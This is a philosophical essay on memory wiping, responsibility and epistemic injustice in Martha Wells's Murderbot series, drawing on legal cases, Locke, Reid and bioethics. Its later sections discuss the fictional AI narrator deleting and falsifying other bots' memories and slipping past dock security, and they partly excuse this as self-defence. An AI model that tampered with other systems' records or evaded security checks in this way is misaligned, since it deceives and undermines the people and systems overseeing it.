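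A court can also infer intent from the circumstances. In *Brown Jordan v. Carmicle*, someone with a lot of IT experience deleted a large amount of data and couldn't credibly explain why. The Company also has plenty of technical expertise, but it can credibly explain that it wanted to rent the SecUnit out again.

So the court probably couldn't presume that the recording would have shown the Company to be at fault. If losing the recording had hurt the family's case, the court could still let the jury hear that the Company had deleted it. This is a fairly mild result for destroying a recording of a massacre, partly because the rule defines intent narrowly. If the Company purged the narrator to hide the massacre from future clients, most people would call that a cover-up, but it wouldn't count as intent under the rule unless the Company was also trying to keep the evidence out of a lawsuit.

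### Wronged as a knower

The miner's family could at least bring a case, but the narrator, which lost its own memory, presumably couldn't sue or give evidence because it was property.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls wrongs of this general kind "epistemic injustice." In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, she argues that someone can be wronged specifically as a knower. In testimonial injustice, hearers believe a speaker less than they should because of prejudice. Her main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whose white jury won't take his word over a white woman's. In hermeneutical injustice, a person can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because society lacks the concepts. For instance, women had trouble complaining about sexual harassment before there was a term for it.

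A purged SecUnit seems to suffer epistemic injustice twice. It first loses what it knew. Fricker's main examples don't include this kind of loss, because the people in them still have their knowledge and others won't listen to it or can't understand it. But the Company deletes a SecUnit's memories because it regards them as its own data, stored in its own equipment, and doesn't recognize that anybody is there to know things. That attitude is close enough to the prejudice Fricker describes for her broad definition to fit. A mugger who gives somebody amnesia also destroys knowledge, but we would call this assault and not epistemic injustice, because the mugger need not think anything about the victim as a knower.

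The SecUnit's legal status suggests that it also can't testify, and the news report about GrayCris shows something similar. Fricker distinguishes an informant, who tells people things, from a mere source of information, such as a tree stump whose rings show its age. She thinks testimonial injustice treats an informant as only a source. The journalists broadcast what the SecUnit saw at DeltFall but show no interest in what it has to say. They even have a picture of it with two of its friends and label it "and bodyguard". They don't realize the bodyguard is the SecUnit, which suits it because it is trying to hide. But they evidently hadn't looked for it either, although it was the first to find the bodies.

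The injustices are separate because a SecUnit can suffer either without the other. One with a perfect memory still couldn't give evidence in the Rim. Conversely, at the end of *Exit Strategy*, Mensah offers the narrator a chance to speak by suggesting a documentary that would include an account of its situation "in your own words". According to Menendez, the narrator finds the idea attractive. Mensah thinks such an account could help Preservation's small existing movement for full citizenship for constructs. But the documentary wouldn't restore the narrator's recording, so the narrator could tell an audience only what it had learned at the mine.

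They also make each other worse. If nobody would call a SecUnit as a witness, its owner has less reason to think that a purge destroys testimony. After the purge, the SecUnit can say little, so nobody notices that they should have asked it. In *Muhammad v. Mathena*, another case under Rule 37(e), a court planned to tell jurors not to doubt one side's story merely because a video was missing, since that side hadn't lost it. The narrator would have benefited from similar advice, because it had no recording to show that it wasn't a murderer and it took its own guilt very seriously.

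Fricker's second kind of injustice may also apply. People in the Rim called a SecUnit that killed its clients "rogue", implying that the cause lay within the SecUnit. The narrator called itself rogue when it told ART what had happened. It had some concept of outside control, but didn't apply that concept to its own case until ART asked.

Some doubts about a SecUnit's word would be fair. Fricker calls a doubt unjust only when it comes from prejudice, and a court could doubt the narrator's recording for a different reason, because hostile code was running in its systems during the massacre. A fair court might reasonably worry that the code had corrupted the recording, and would want to compare it with others. That worry is a reason to examine the evidence of one infected SecUnit, but it doesn't justify a rule against evidence from all of them.

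### What the evidence supports

The best remaining argument that the Company meant to conceal something is that it purged the narrator only "a few times" in many contracts, so somebody must have chosen which memories to delete, and they chose a massacre. But a technician who only wanted to stop a guard from freezing on duty would have chosen the same memory. The novellas therefore leave open whether concealment was the purpose.

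It is much easier to show that the purge had the effect of hiding wrongs, though only some of them. It hid what this SecUnit had done to particular people, and probably whatever its storage would have revealed about the Company's security. It also made the sabotage harder to discover, but the main obstacle was that the mine was closed and missing from the map. The purge did not hide the Rim's use of constructs as weapons, and the narrator still remembered clients who had tortured it.

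The Company always knew about the massacre, and anyone with access to the accident records could look up the number of dead. The narrator had been there but didn't know the name of the mine until ART found it in those records.

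## Is the narrator to blame for killings it did not choose and can barely remember?

The narrator took part in the deaths of 57 people and for about four years thought it might have murdered them. Whether it is to blame depends on how much control it had during the massacre. The purge may also matter, since some philosophers have held that people aren't accountable for what they have completely forgotten. The two issues are easy to confuse here because the lost memory might have shown whether the narrator had any control.

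### Control during the massacre

A person can cause a death without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. Another entry, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), explains that philosophers usually praise or blame someone for an action only if the person had enough control over it (the control condition) and knew enough about what they were doing (the epistemic condition). Whether the narrator is to blame depends mainly on the control condition.

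In their influential account of control, *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that an action come from the agent's own "mechanism" and that this mechanism respond to reasons. A mechanism is the way an action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation. It responds to reasons if the agent can recognize good reasons for acting differently and would act on at least some of them. Fischer and Ravizza ask more of the agent's ability to recognize reasons than of her readiness to act on them, so someone who sees what she ought to do and doesn't do it can still be responsible.

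Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, illustrates guidance control with a driver who steers his car to the right. He doesn't know that the steering is broken and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. He couldn't have gone anywhere else, but he did guide the car, which he wouldn't have done if he had jerked the wheel during a seizure. Fischer concludes that people can be responsible for an action even when they had no alternative.

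This is relevant to SecUnits because a governor module takes away most of their alternatives. Suppose an owner orders a SecUnit to shoot a prisoner it hates, and it shoots him gladly. The module would have punished a refusal, but it played no part in the shooting, so on Fischer's view it does not excuse the SecUnit. A SecUnit that fires only because the module would otherwise burn its brain has a much better excuse.

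### What each explanation would mean

If the narrator had hacked its module in order to kill, it would clearly have met the control condition, because it would have formed a plan, removed an obstacle and carried the plan out. Readers could still dispute how much blame an enslaved guard deserves for attacking the people who rented it, since Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility and blameworthiness as separate matters.

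The narrator's other explanation, a catastrophic failure of its governor module, would excuse it less easily than it seems to think. The module is mostly a restraint. If the module had simply stopped working, the narrator's next actions would have been its own choice, just as after a hack. The failure would excuse the killings only if it also took over the narrator's body or severely impaired its reasoning. The narrator tells the survey team that it lost control of its systems, which suggests something like this. It also later spent about four years without a working module and massacred nobody, which counts against the idea that it kills when nothing restrains it.

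It discovers at the mine that the cause was hostile code from outside, so under the control condition the narrator is clearly not to blame. In *Replies*, a later exchange with critics, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) write that someone under direct and significant manipulation lacks control and is "like a marionette". The narrator uses nearly the same image when it calls a SecUnit under outside control a "gun puppet".

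The code may have moved the SecUnits' limbs directly, in which case the narrator didn't act at all. Or it may have given the SecUnits an urge to attack, so that in some sense they did what they wanted. But they attacked one another as well as the humans, to no purpose, which is hard to explain if they were still responding to reasons.

Even if the infected SecUnits had fought intelligently, Fischer would say that the reasoning wasn't their own. He draws a comparison with the secret mind control in *The Manchurian Candidate*, a thriller about a brainwashed assassin. Derk Pereboom reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer says the same of Plum, a character in Pereboom's thought experiments. On Fischer's view, Plum isn't responsible when someone manipulates him directly, because the mechanism he acts from isn't his.

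The philosopher Michael Bratman is less sure that manipulation always excuses the person manipulated. He imagines a neurosurgeon who secretly operates on him and leaves him with a new, orderly set of desires that respond well to reasons. The surgeon behaved badly, but Bratman thinks she may still have produced a responsible agent. He might be right about that case, but nothing at Ganaka Pit suggests that the code left the SecUnits with orderly minds, so his doubt doesn't apply to them.

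The narrator spent four years holding itself responsible for the massacre, but on Fischer and Ravizza's theory this didn't make it responsible. They think people make their deliberation their own partly by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing themselves as fair targets of praise and blame for what they do. But they require the agent to have taken responsibility beforehand, and for a particular way of acting. Before the massacre, the narrator had presumably never accepted responsibility for whatever a stranger's code might do with its body, and it couldn't do so retroactively by feeling guilty.

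People can also be responsible for something they did without control if they are to blame for losing control. The usual example is a man who drinks too much and then hurts someone, and Fischer and Ravizza trace his responsibility back to the drinking. The narrator did nothing comparable before the killings. The Company sent it to the mine, its makers built it to connect to SecSystem, and its module kept it from investigating other systems without orders. It has less excuse now that it knows such code exists and can defend itself. If it carelessly let in similar code and killed people again, it would be partly responsible because of that carelessness.

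Slocombe and Dennis reach the same verdict on the massacre. They write that the narrator did kill humans but "lacks culpability in terms of controlling its own actions". They rely largely on its remark about the machines losing their minds, and contrast the narrator with the four ComfortUnits, who kept enough of their minds to act voluntarily. The remark is rather weak support, because it is a figure of speech that also covers drones. The fighting among the SecUnits is better evidence for the same conclusion.

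The narrator was not to blame for the killings when they happened, and that conclusion doesn't depend on Fischer and Ravizza's theory either. P. F. Strawson thought blame is a response to the ill will or indifference people show others, and the narrator showed the miners neither. For J. J. C. Smart, to hold someone responsible is roughly to think that they would have behaved differently if given a motive, and no threat or reward would have stopped an infected SecUnit.

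### Locke on forgotten deeds

The narrator had done nothing wrong, so there was no guilt for the purge to remove. A better test of whether a purge could ever remove guilt is a hypothetical SecUnit that switched off its module and murdered a client while thinking clearly, and whose owner's technicians then erased the memory.

John Locke would probably have said that this SecUnit is no longer accountable, at least if the purge was complete. In the chapter on identity that he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, Locke separates the human being, or "man", from the person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* explains. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself the same at different times and places, and it reaches back only as far as its consciousness does. Locke calls "person" a forensic term, meaning that it concerns who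 is accountable for which actions. If Socrates awake has no consciousness of what Socrates thought while asleep, punishing him for it would be like punishing a man for what his twin did.

Locke saw the obvious objection that courts punish a man for what he did when drunk, even if he never remembers it. He answered that human judges have to punish the man because the court can prove he did it, while he can't prove he is unconscious of it. On Judgment Day, Locke thought, when God can see into every heart, nobody will have to answer for what he knows nothing of.

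That answer works less well for a purged SecUnit. Its owner's technicians could testify that they had deleted the recording, and an expert could inspect the storage to confirm it. A court that accepted Locke's reasoning might then have to let the SecUnit off for murder, because it could prove its memory loss, which the drunkard can't.

The residue complicates this because no technician can certify what remains in organic tissue. Locke requires people to be able to recall a past action with the same consciousness they had of it at first. A few images and a feeling of dread fall well short of that, though they are more than the drunkard has. Knowing that one killed somebody wouldn't be enough, because one can know that from a newspaper. On this reading, a murderer with only residue would be accountable for some moments of the crime and perhaps not for the rest, which is very odd.

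Scholars disagree about whether Locke meant memory when he wrote of consciousness. Some think a person's past includes whatever actions the person experiences as their own. On this view, a murderer left with only a trace of the memory might still be accountable if the killing felt like their own act, as it does to the narrator. Margaret Atherton takes consciousness to be a single continuing centre of thought, like the single life of an animal. On her reading, a purge is irrelevant as long as the same centre continues afterwards.

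The memory reading has the troubling implication that an owner could absolve a murderer by deleting a file. The murderer could also try this itself, since the narrator can clear its own data storage. A SecUnit without organic tissue could plan a killing, schedule the deletion of its memory of the act, and be innocent once the deletion was complete.

Locke also couldn't rule out that someone might seem to remember doing something that somebody else had done, and he trusted God's goodness not to let anyone be punished because of such an error. The narrator has had a false memory, in *System Collapse*, so it would be unwise to make its accountability depend on its memory.

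### Reid's forgetful general

Thomas Reid published the best-known objection to Locke in 1785. Reid imagines a boy who is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. The boy grows up to be a brave officer, who still remembers the flogging when he captures an enemy's standard. Later he becomes a general, who remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. If memory makes someone the same person, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general must be the same person as the boy. But the general can't remember being the boy, so by Locke's theory he also must not be the same person. Reid concludes that the theory contradicts itself.

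A purge differs slightly from this story because it may delete the crime along with everything that happened soon afterwards. There might then be no stage in between, like the officer, that remembers both. But the argument also works through the time before the crime. Suppose the purged SecUnit remembers its first contract, and the murderer remembered it too. Both are then the same person as the SecUnit on that contract, so they are the same person as each other. To avoid this, the owner would have to delete every memory from before the crime as well.

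Reid himself held that memory is neither necessary nor sufficient for being the same person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* reports. For him, any memory left after a purge would be evidence of what a SecUnit did, but wouldn't make the deed its own. Like many of Locke's early critics, Reid thought that identity rests on an immaterial soul, and the novellas don't say whether constructs have one. But his objection to basing identity on memory doesn't depend on a soul. A SecUnit's body and organic brain survive a purge, and that seems enough to make the purged SecUnit answerable for the murder.

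Locke's defenders can avoid the contradiction by denying, as Atherton does, that consciousness is memory. This defence is reasonable, but it also removes the reason for thinking that a purge ends accountability.

### A prisoner who could not remember his crime

A real court has faced the same issue. Vernon Madison killed a police officer in Alabama in 1985, and a jury found him guilty of capital murder. Decades later, on death row, he had several strokes, and doctors diagnosed vascular dementia. His lawyers argued that the state couldn't execute him, in part because he no longer remembered the crime.

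In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–3 that forgetting a crime does not by itself bar an execution under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments. The prisoner must be able to reach a "rational understanding" of why the state wants to execute him. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, pointed out that people can understand events they don't remember, such as the American Civil War. Someone who blacked out during a crime and learned about it later could likewise see why the state wanted to punish him.

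Memory loss can still count if it combines with other problems, for example when a prisoner forgets new information so quickly that he can't retain the explanation. The Court didn't decide whether Madison had the necessary understanding. It sent the case back because the Alabama court might have wrongly assumed that only delusions, not dementia, could make a prisoner unfit for execution. The dissenters objected mainly that Madison's lawyers had changed their argument after the Court took the case.

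A SecUnit that had murdered people would usually pass this test after a purge. The narrator had lost its recording of the killings, but it understood why people would hold 57 deaths against it. A SecUnit whose owner purged it every night might fail, since it would have to learn about its crime again each morning.

*Madison* sets a minimum standard for executing someone whom a jury has already convicted, so it can't show that a purged SecUnit deserves punishment. But it does fit the view that forgetting doesn't remove guilt. It doesn't address the problem that a defendant who can't remember the event may understand an accusation completely and still have no idea whether it is true. Madison didn't have this problem because he was tried long before his strokes, while the narrator lost its memory without any hearing that the novellas mention.

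### The lorry driver

ART was right to call the narrator's discovery good news as far as blame goes, but the narrator still felt awful. In his essay "Moral Luck", the philosopher Bernard Williams described a feeling that may explain this. In his example, a lorry driver who is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed hits and kills a child who runs into the road. Any bystander can regret the death, but the driver also regrets having caused it, which Williams called agent-regret.

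*Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) observes that we would expect such a driver to feel something like self-reproach, even though he did nothing wrong. Most people would be uneasy about a driver who let himself be talked out of this feeling at once and carried on with his day, although the feeling might seem to be a mistake if he knows he isn't at fault.

Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, takes the feeling seriously because people understand themselves partly through the particular things they have done, including accidents. He looks for ways to respond to such people without blaming them, and considers what we might learn from tort law and restorative justice. By that standard, "good news" is an incomplete response to the narrator, because it addresses the blame but not the fact that the narrator has to go on living as someone whose guns killed people.

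But agent-regret may be the wrong name for what the narrator feels. The lorry driver had chosen to drive, and his driving unintentionally caused the death. During the massacre the narrator may not have been doing anything, because the code was controlling its body. A closer comparison would be a driver who sits helplessly in the cab while a hacker steers the lorry into the child. He would be horrified, but he would be another of the hacker's victims, and it would be false for him to say that he had killed anyone. Unlike this driver, the narrator hadn't even chosen to be there, because the Company had sent it to the mine.

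This objection is mostly right, but the comparison with a hijacked lorry oversimplifies the case a little. A lorry is separate from its driver, whereas the narrator's guns are in its own arms, and it still has images of the killing. A man who has his first seizure at the wheel and kills a child also did nothing, by Fischer's standard, but if he said "I killed her" we wouldn't think him confused. The narrator's case falls between his and the hijacked driver's, because its own body did the killing but the cause came from outside. The narrator is closer to a victim than to Williams's driver. Its distress still makes sense, as long as it doesn't take the distress as proof of guilt.

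The driver also knows which child he killed, while the narrator doesn't know whom it killed or how many. Daniel Telech argues that Williams and others focus too much on the individual in their accounts of agent-regret. Ganaka Pit is a good example of the limits of that focus, because the narrator can't pick out its own share of the deaths and regret only those. It can feel terrible about all 57, including people it never touched, or about none in particular.

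### Two SecUnits with the same images

Suppose an owner purges two SecUnits after two massacres. One had hacked its governor module and murdered its clients. The other had killed its clients because hostile code was controlling it. By coincidence, the purges leave both with the same few images and the same dread.

The murderer is still guilty. It had control when it killed, it is the same SecUnit as before, and it can understand what it did if someone tells it. The purge destroyed a record of the murder but did not change what happened. For the same reason, the other SecUnit is still innocent. But neither can tell which one it is by examining its own mind.

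The loss is much worse for the innocent SecUnit, because the recording would have cleared it. Without that recording, if it is honest, it has to admit that it might be a murderer, and the more it cares about the people who died, the more that possibility will trouble it. The murderer has lost evidence that would have convicted it, and can tell itself that its module probably failed.

The narrator was innocent before it went to RaviHyral, but it did not know this. It found out only because the mine's computers still held their records. If somebody had wiped those too, the narrator would never have known.

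## Can wiping an artificial worker's memory ever be justified?

After the massacre, the Company had a SecUnit that had killed people while a stranger's code controlled it. It couldn't responsibly have rented the unit out the next day without doing something to it. Wells never has the Company explain the purge, but its defense is fairly easy to imagine, and parts of it are stronger than one might expect.

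### Hostile code and the next client

The code is the best reason for a purge, because at first nobody could have been sure where in the SecUnits it was stored. People often erase the affected storage when they find a virus on a computer, and an armed machine calls for much more caution.

But a technician could have copied the storage to an isolated computer, studied the code there, and only then cleaned the SecUnit. Other mines with the same kind of SecSystem could have used the copy to recognise the code. The purge also doesn't look much like disinfection. The Company needed to erase all of the narrator's storage if the code might have been anywhere in it, yet it evidently left a good deal in place. If the Company knew where the code was, it could have removed it and kept the recording.

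The Company also had a duty to its next clients, whose lives might depend on a guard that didn't freeze. The narrator's shutdown in *System Collapse* shows that this worry is reasonable. However, a purge leaves in place the biological memory, which "clings to traumatic flashes", according to Scientific American's *The Neuroscience of Murderbot's Cyborg Brain*, so the guard could still freeze but would know less about why.

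The Company's clients also got a guard that was wrong about itself. In *Should We Be Erasing Memories?*, Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu imagine a soldier who has forgotten what he did in a war. He may misjudge how brave or cruel he is, which could matter in a crisis, and he may get a nasty surprise when he finds the evidence. Murderbot's position is very similar, except that its surprise at the mine was partly a good one. The Company would have protected its clients better by fixing SecSystem's defences, keeping the SecUnit off duty until somebody had examined it, and telling the next client what had happened.

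### Privacy and mercy

The dead miners had some claim to privacy. The narrator's storage probably held recordings of their conversations as well as their deaths. A miner's widow might well object to a rented guard carrying those recordings from one contract to the next, where a hacker could access them.

Human guards also see their clients at their worst, and employers make them promise to keep quiet about it. The Company could have locked the file, or moved it to an archive that the families controlled. Deleting it took the choice away from any relatives who might have wanted to see it. Privacy doesn't seem to be strict in the Rim anyway, since the news report about GrayCris shows the narrator's view of the bodies at DeltFall.

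Mercy is a more appealing reason for wiping a memory. If a few images of the massacre can trouble the narrator for years, a complete recording might have been unbearable, and erasing it seems kind.

Doctors who treat people for terrible memories often try to weaken the feeling and leave the memory of the facts alone. Propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure, blocks the stress hormones that help the brain store emotional events. *Beyond Therapy*, a 2003 report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, describes an experiment with the drug. Larry Cahill and his colleagues showed volunteers slides while telling them either a dull story or a tragic one. Two weeks later, people who had heard the tragic story remembered much more than those who had heard the dull one, unless they had received propranolol an hour before the slides. Those who had received it found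 the tragic story very sad at the time, but later remembered it no better than the dull one.

The Council also reports a small trial by Roger Pitman and his colleagues, who gave emergency patients propranolol within six hours of a trauma, mostly a car accident, and for ten more days. After a month, these patients had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those on a placebo. After three months, symptoms were about the same in both groups, though the propranolol patients had weaker physical reactions to reminders of the event. The benefit was modest, and the drug didn't erase patients' memories of the trauma.

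Completely deleting a bot's memories might be merciful, if bots can suffer from their memories at all. A purge can't do the same for a SecUnit, because it removes the memory of what happened but not the dread.

The Company might still answer that the alternative was to scrap the unit, as it tries to do in the television finale when the narrator freezes in front of the workers. If those were the only two choices, the purge saved the narrator's life, and a technician who had no say in the decision could perform it with a fairly clear conscience. But the Company could have kept the SecUnit alive with its memory intact and given it other work, or none, so it can't excuse the purge by pointing to a worse option it would have chosen instead.

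### Is there a duty to remember?

For more than twenty years, philosophers have argued about altering human memories, and the Council's report is one of the most cautious contributions. The Council worries that people who dull a memory will misjudge the event. Someone who takes a drug to ease the memory of seeing a murder, for example, may come to feel that the murder wasn't so terrible. The Council also thinks that a community has to remember some events, such as the Holocaust, and admits that this obligation falls on survivors "disproportionately, one might even say unfairly" (quoted in Yang, 2025, *The problem of moral obligation to preserve or erase memories*). Still, it wouldn't force anyone to keep a terrible memory for the benefit of others, and it says the rest of us ought to help survivors live with theirs.

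Liao and Sandberg (2008) think, in *The normativity of memory modification*, that people may decide for themselves whether to alter their memories, as long as they don't harm others, don't harm themselves in certain ways, and have no duty to keep the memory. In a Big Think interview, *Erase Memories to Achieve Your Own “Eternal Sunshine”*, Liao says that wiping all of one's memories would obviously harm oneself, and that taking a drug to feel less guilty about committing a crime would harm others. With Savulescu, Liao and Sandberg also suggest that some memories are such important evidence that their owner has a duty to keep them, unless the memories are very traumatic.

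That exception matters because the memories that others most need are often the worst ones. Yang discusses a woman who witnesses a crime while hiding in a closet and wants doctors to erase the memory. It seems cruel to make her keep it, but also irresponsible to erase it when she is the only witness and the criminal is still free. Yang's solution is for her to record her testimony and help the police produce a sketch first, so that she no longer has to suffer the memory to preserve the evidence.

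Yang also argues that human memory is too unreliable to support a strict duty to preserve it as evidence. This argument seems weaker, since unreliable evidence can still help catch a murderer, and it hardly applies to SecUnits, whose recordings are exact. The point about recorded testimony applies even better to SecUnits than to people, because a witness loses some of what she saw when she puts it into words, while a technician can copy a SecUnit's recording in full. The Company could have preserved all the evidence in the narrator's memory by copying it before removing it.

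*Disembodied neurorights?*, a 2026 article on memory modification, cites a warning by Zawadzki and Adamczyk that someone who removes a bad memory may also lose the chance to make something good of it. The narrator frees Tlacey's ComfortUnit for the sake of the four at Ganaka Pit, which it could do only because it had found out about them. It would be unfair to tell a trauma patient to keep her nightmares because they might one day inspire her, but the warning is a reason to let her decide.

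The two sides disagree about how far people may go in altering their own memories, but neither gives an employer permission to alter a worker's. The Council warns about jobs in which memory-numbing drugs become part of the work, and remarks that perhaps nobody has more to gain from blocking the memory of an evil than the person who did it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, adds that upsetting memories can themselves be part of a claim for damages, so whoever caused the distress may save money if the victim forgets.

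### What a permissible wipe would require

The debate suggests several conditions for wiping a SecUnit's memory. The SecUnit should agree to the wipe. Somebody should tell it beforehand what it will lose, and tell it afterwards that the wipe took place. Anyone whose safety depends on the missing information should also hear about the wipe. If the memory is evidence, a copy should go to someone who isn't responsible for what it shows. The wipe should remove no more than its purpose requires.

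A SecUnit with a working governor module can't freely consent to anything its owner proposes, including a memory purge, because the module can punish a refusal. The owner would have to switch the module off before asking, which no company in the Corporation Rim would do. Even if the SecUnit did consent, it might not remember doing so after the purge, so it would need a recording of its agreement, preferably one it trusted.

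Wiping an artificial worker's memory can be justified in an emergency when the worker is unable to consent. The SecUnits at Ganaka Pit could not consent while the malware was running, and a technician who could have stopped them by deleting their memories should have done so at once. Doctors operate on unconscious patients for much the same reason. But the emergency would have justified only what was necessary to stop the killing. Once the SecUnits had recovered, the technician should have told them what had happened and offered to restore any memories that could be restored safely.

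The Company's purge fails nearly all of this. There is no sign that anyone asked the narrator, and with a governor module in its head, its answer would have meant little. The narrator knew it had been purged but not how the massacre had happened, and the survey team rented it without hearing about the 57 deaths. The mine's own recordings survived, but that doesn't count in the Company's favor, because the narrator had to find them for itself in an abandoned tunnel. In the television version a copy of the memories exists, but only the Company controls it, and such a copy mostly benefits the owner.

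A free SecUnit on Preservation could meet the conditions. It might give its recording of a massacre to Mensah or a court, ask a friend to delete the original, and leave itself a note explaining why. That would be its own choice and hard to object to, although the wipe wouldn't remove the residue and the SecUnit might regret it.

### The guard bot at the docks

Murderbot does to others some of what the Company did to it. In the first chapter of *Artificial Condition*, it is crossing a transit ring to find a ship when a bot guarding the entrance to the commercial docks pings it. Murderbot says it "didn't hurt" the bot, and only broke through its defences and deleted its record of their meeting. It didn't ask the bot's permission, tell it afterwards or leave a copy of the record with anyone. Murderbot describes this in a single sentence, then complains about how crowded the docks are.

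A few pages later, the ship ART briefly lowers its defences, and Murderbot sees that ART could crush it through the feed and strip its memory. Murderbot is terrified. The inside of its head has been its own for more than 33,000 hours and, it says, "I wanted to keep me the way I was". Murderbot doesn't consider that the guard bot might have wanted the same.

The narrator's best excuse is self-defence. It was legally property, and if the bot had reported it, the Company or somebody else might have captured it, purged it again or destroyed it. The bot was only doing its job, but people may sometimes defend themselves even against an innocent threat, if they do no more harm than necessary.

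The narrator's deletion seems excusable, though it wasn't clearly the only option. Shortly afterwards, the narrator gets into the private docks by telling the security system not to notice that it has no authorization, and boards ART by claiming to be a free bot on its way home to its guardian. It could perhaps have told the guard bot the same lie. But a lie would have left a record of a strange bot at the docks, which might have helped someone trace it, and the narrator had very little time to think.

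The narrator stood to lose its freedom and possibly its life. The Company could say that it was protecting itself too, but it stood to lose only money or, at worst, its reputation, and it had complete power over the SecUnit whose memory it deleted.

The small scope of the deletion also helps justify it, but scope should be judged by the memory's importance to the bot, not its length. One minute from Ganaka Pit would have been worth more to the narrator than a month of standing in a corridor. The guard bot lost its memory of a brief encounter with a stranger, which it presumably didn't need to understand its own life. The deletion could still have harmed it. If a supervisor had discovered the break-in and accused the bot of letting an intruder through, the bot would have had no record with which to defend itself, and might have concluded that it was faulty, as the narrator did.

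The narrator knew too little about the bot to excuse the deletion on the grounds that its mind was simple. A simple enough bot has no view of itself to get wrong and loses very little when it forgets a meeting, but the narrator knew almost nothing about this one. The narrator was also about to make a bad mistake on the same subject. It believed that transports don't talk in words and that evil ones were a fantasy from the serials, until ART spoke to it. People in the Rim are just as confident that constructs don't mind what happens to them. The excuse is also dangerously convenient, because whoever wants to delete the memory usually gets to judge how simple the mind is.

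So self-defence is the main justification, and the small scope keeps the harm in proportion. The narrator's deletion of its trip from a friendly cargo ship's memory is harder to defend, unless the ship agreed to it, because the narrator could have asked. Open Letters Review's *Platform Decay by Martha Wells* quotes a passage from the eighth book in which the narrator is still altering memories, this time while riding on a cargo bot's back. The bot notices and starts to ask what the narrator is doing there, but before it can finish, the narrator removes its memory of the alert and tells it "everything was fine". The narrator has an excellent reason, because it is on its way to rescue Mensah's family, but this time it replaces what the bot knew with something false.

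The narrator may not be holding others to a standard it breaks itself, since in these passages it says only that it wants to keep its own memories, never that deleting memories is always wrong. It does have scruples about machines. In the same chapter as the guard bot, it says that it could hack a transport into wanting it aboard but would rather not, because spending that long with such a ship "just seemed creepy". It apparently minds more about deceiving a machine it has to live with than one it will never see again. Plenty of people are like that, but the guard bot's memory still belonged to the guard bot, even though the narrator was in a hurry.

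### Trauma support in "Home"

Later stories show other ways of treating a bad memory. In "Home", Mensah has recently returned to Preservation after GrayCris held her hostage. She breaks into a cold sweat in an office because it is exactly as big as the room where her captors kept her. She wishes she could separate herself from everything that happened, but she can't.

The narrator is surprised that she hasn't had the Retrieved Client Protocol, the standard trauma support for clients who survive events such as abduction. Someone offered it to her on the gunship, but she didn't want a corporation's specialist "poking around in her emotions". In the Rim, clients have to pay for it. So the corporations know that people need help after frightening experiences, and they sell that help to clients but purge the memories of guards who go through the same experiences.

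Preservation provides similar support for free. Volescu, another member of the survey team, goes regularly to a trauma unit on the planet, and Bharadwaj uses a smaller one on the station. Mensah says she might have time later, which the narrator recognises as a lie. When a journalist startles her so badly that she trembles, the narrator offers her a hug, although it dislikes being touched. It then suggests that she go to Station Medical, as Bharadwaj does. Her first thought is that she would have to tell the staff there what was wrong.

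Mensah's treatment depends on her memory. She has to talk about what happened, which is why she is reluctant. She is also free to refuse. The narrator nags her a little but leaves the decision to her, even though it can see that she is making a poor one.

A purge would also have suited Mensah badly because deleting her captivity to spare her the fear would probably have deleted the rescue too. While she sits in the office, Murderbot keeps sending her absurd requests for weapons. The messages remind her of the moment during her captivity when it pinged her feed and she knew that rescue was possible, and that memory helps her stay in the room.

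### The emotion checks in *Platform Decay*

By *Platform Decay*, the narrator is having treatment too, and has installed a mental health module. SuperSummary's *Platform Decay* guide says that Bharadwaj, whom it describes as the narrator's therapist, suggested the module. Skiffy and Fanty's *Book Review* says the module is meant to help with the flashbacks and hallucinations that followed the narrator's earlier ordeals. Wells told Sarah Wendell, on Wendell's podcast, that she wanted to show the narrator recovering a little from the events of *Network Effect* and *System Collapse*.

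The reviewer b3en explains in *Platform Decay, by Martha Wells* that the module monitors the organic neural tissue and pings the narrator when it detects something unusual there. The reader enne, in *Platform Decay*, quotes the narrator as saying that the tissue has produced "weird chemicals or whatever". The narrator then has to say what it is feeling, and its answers appear in brackets after the words "Emotion check". One answer is "Angry", after which the narrator says that it's never a good idea to do complicated things, like coding, while angry, and that it does this all the time.

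The new module resembles the governor module in some ways. Both sit in the narrator's head, monitor it and interrupt it at inconvenient moments. But the narrator installed the new one itself, if reluctantly, and a governor module prevented a SecUnit from even sulking, while this one only prompts the narrator with a question that it can apparently answer sarcastically.

The checks also work on what a purge leaves behind in the narrator, but they don't delete it. Winter Is Coming's *Platform Decay is exactly what we wanted from Martha Wells's Murderbot next* is right that the module doesn't "fix" the narrator or remove its anxiety. The module gets the narrator to notice and name a feeling. That may be a small thing, but it matters because the narrator had spent years after Ganaka Pit with a dread it couldn't explain. Enne finds the device shallower than the breakdown in *System Collapse*, and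 the jokes do make it easy to miss how serious it is. But Wells takes the recovery seriously, and says in an interview with Byrd (2026), *Martha Wells on Platform Decay, Found Families, and What's Next for Murderbot*, that the series now follows the narrator's mental health "very closely".

The narrator has also begun to consider what other people will have to remember. Everything Is Better With Dragons' *Platform Decay, by Martha Wells* (2026) notes that the narrator weighs whether the humans will be traumatised when deciding what to do, and that it kills hardly anyone in the book. When rich raiders attack the family's aircraft for sport, it subdues all seven. SuperSummary says it later tells Farai, one of Mensah's partners, that it had been prepared to kill them, and that what mattered was knowing she wouldn't hate it if it did.
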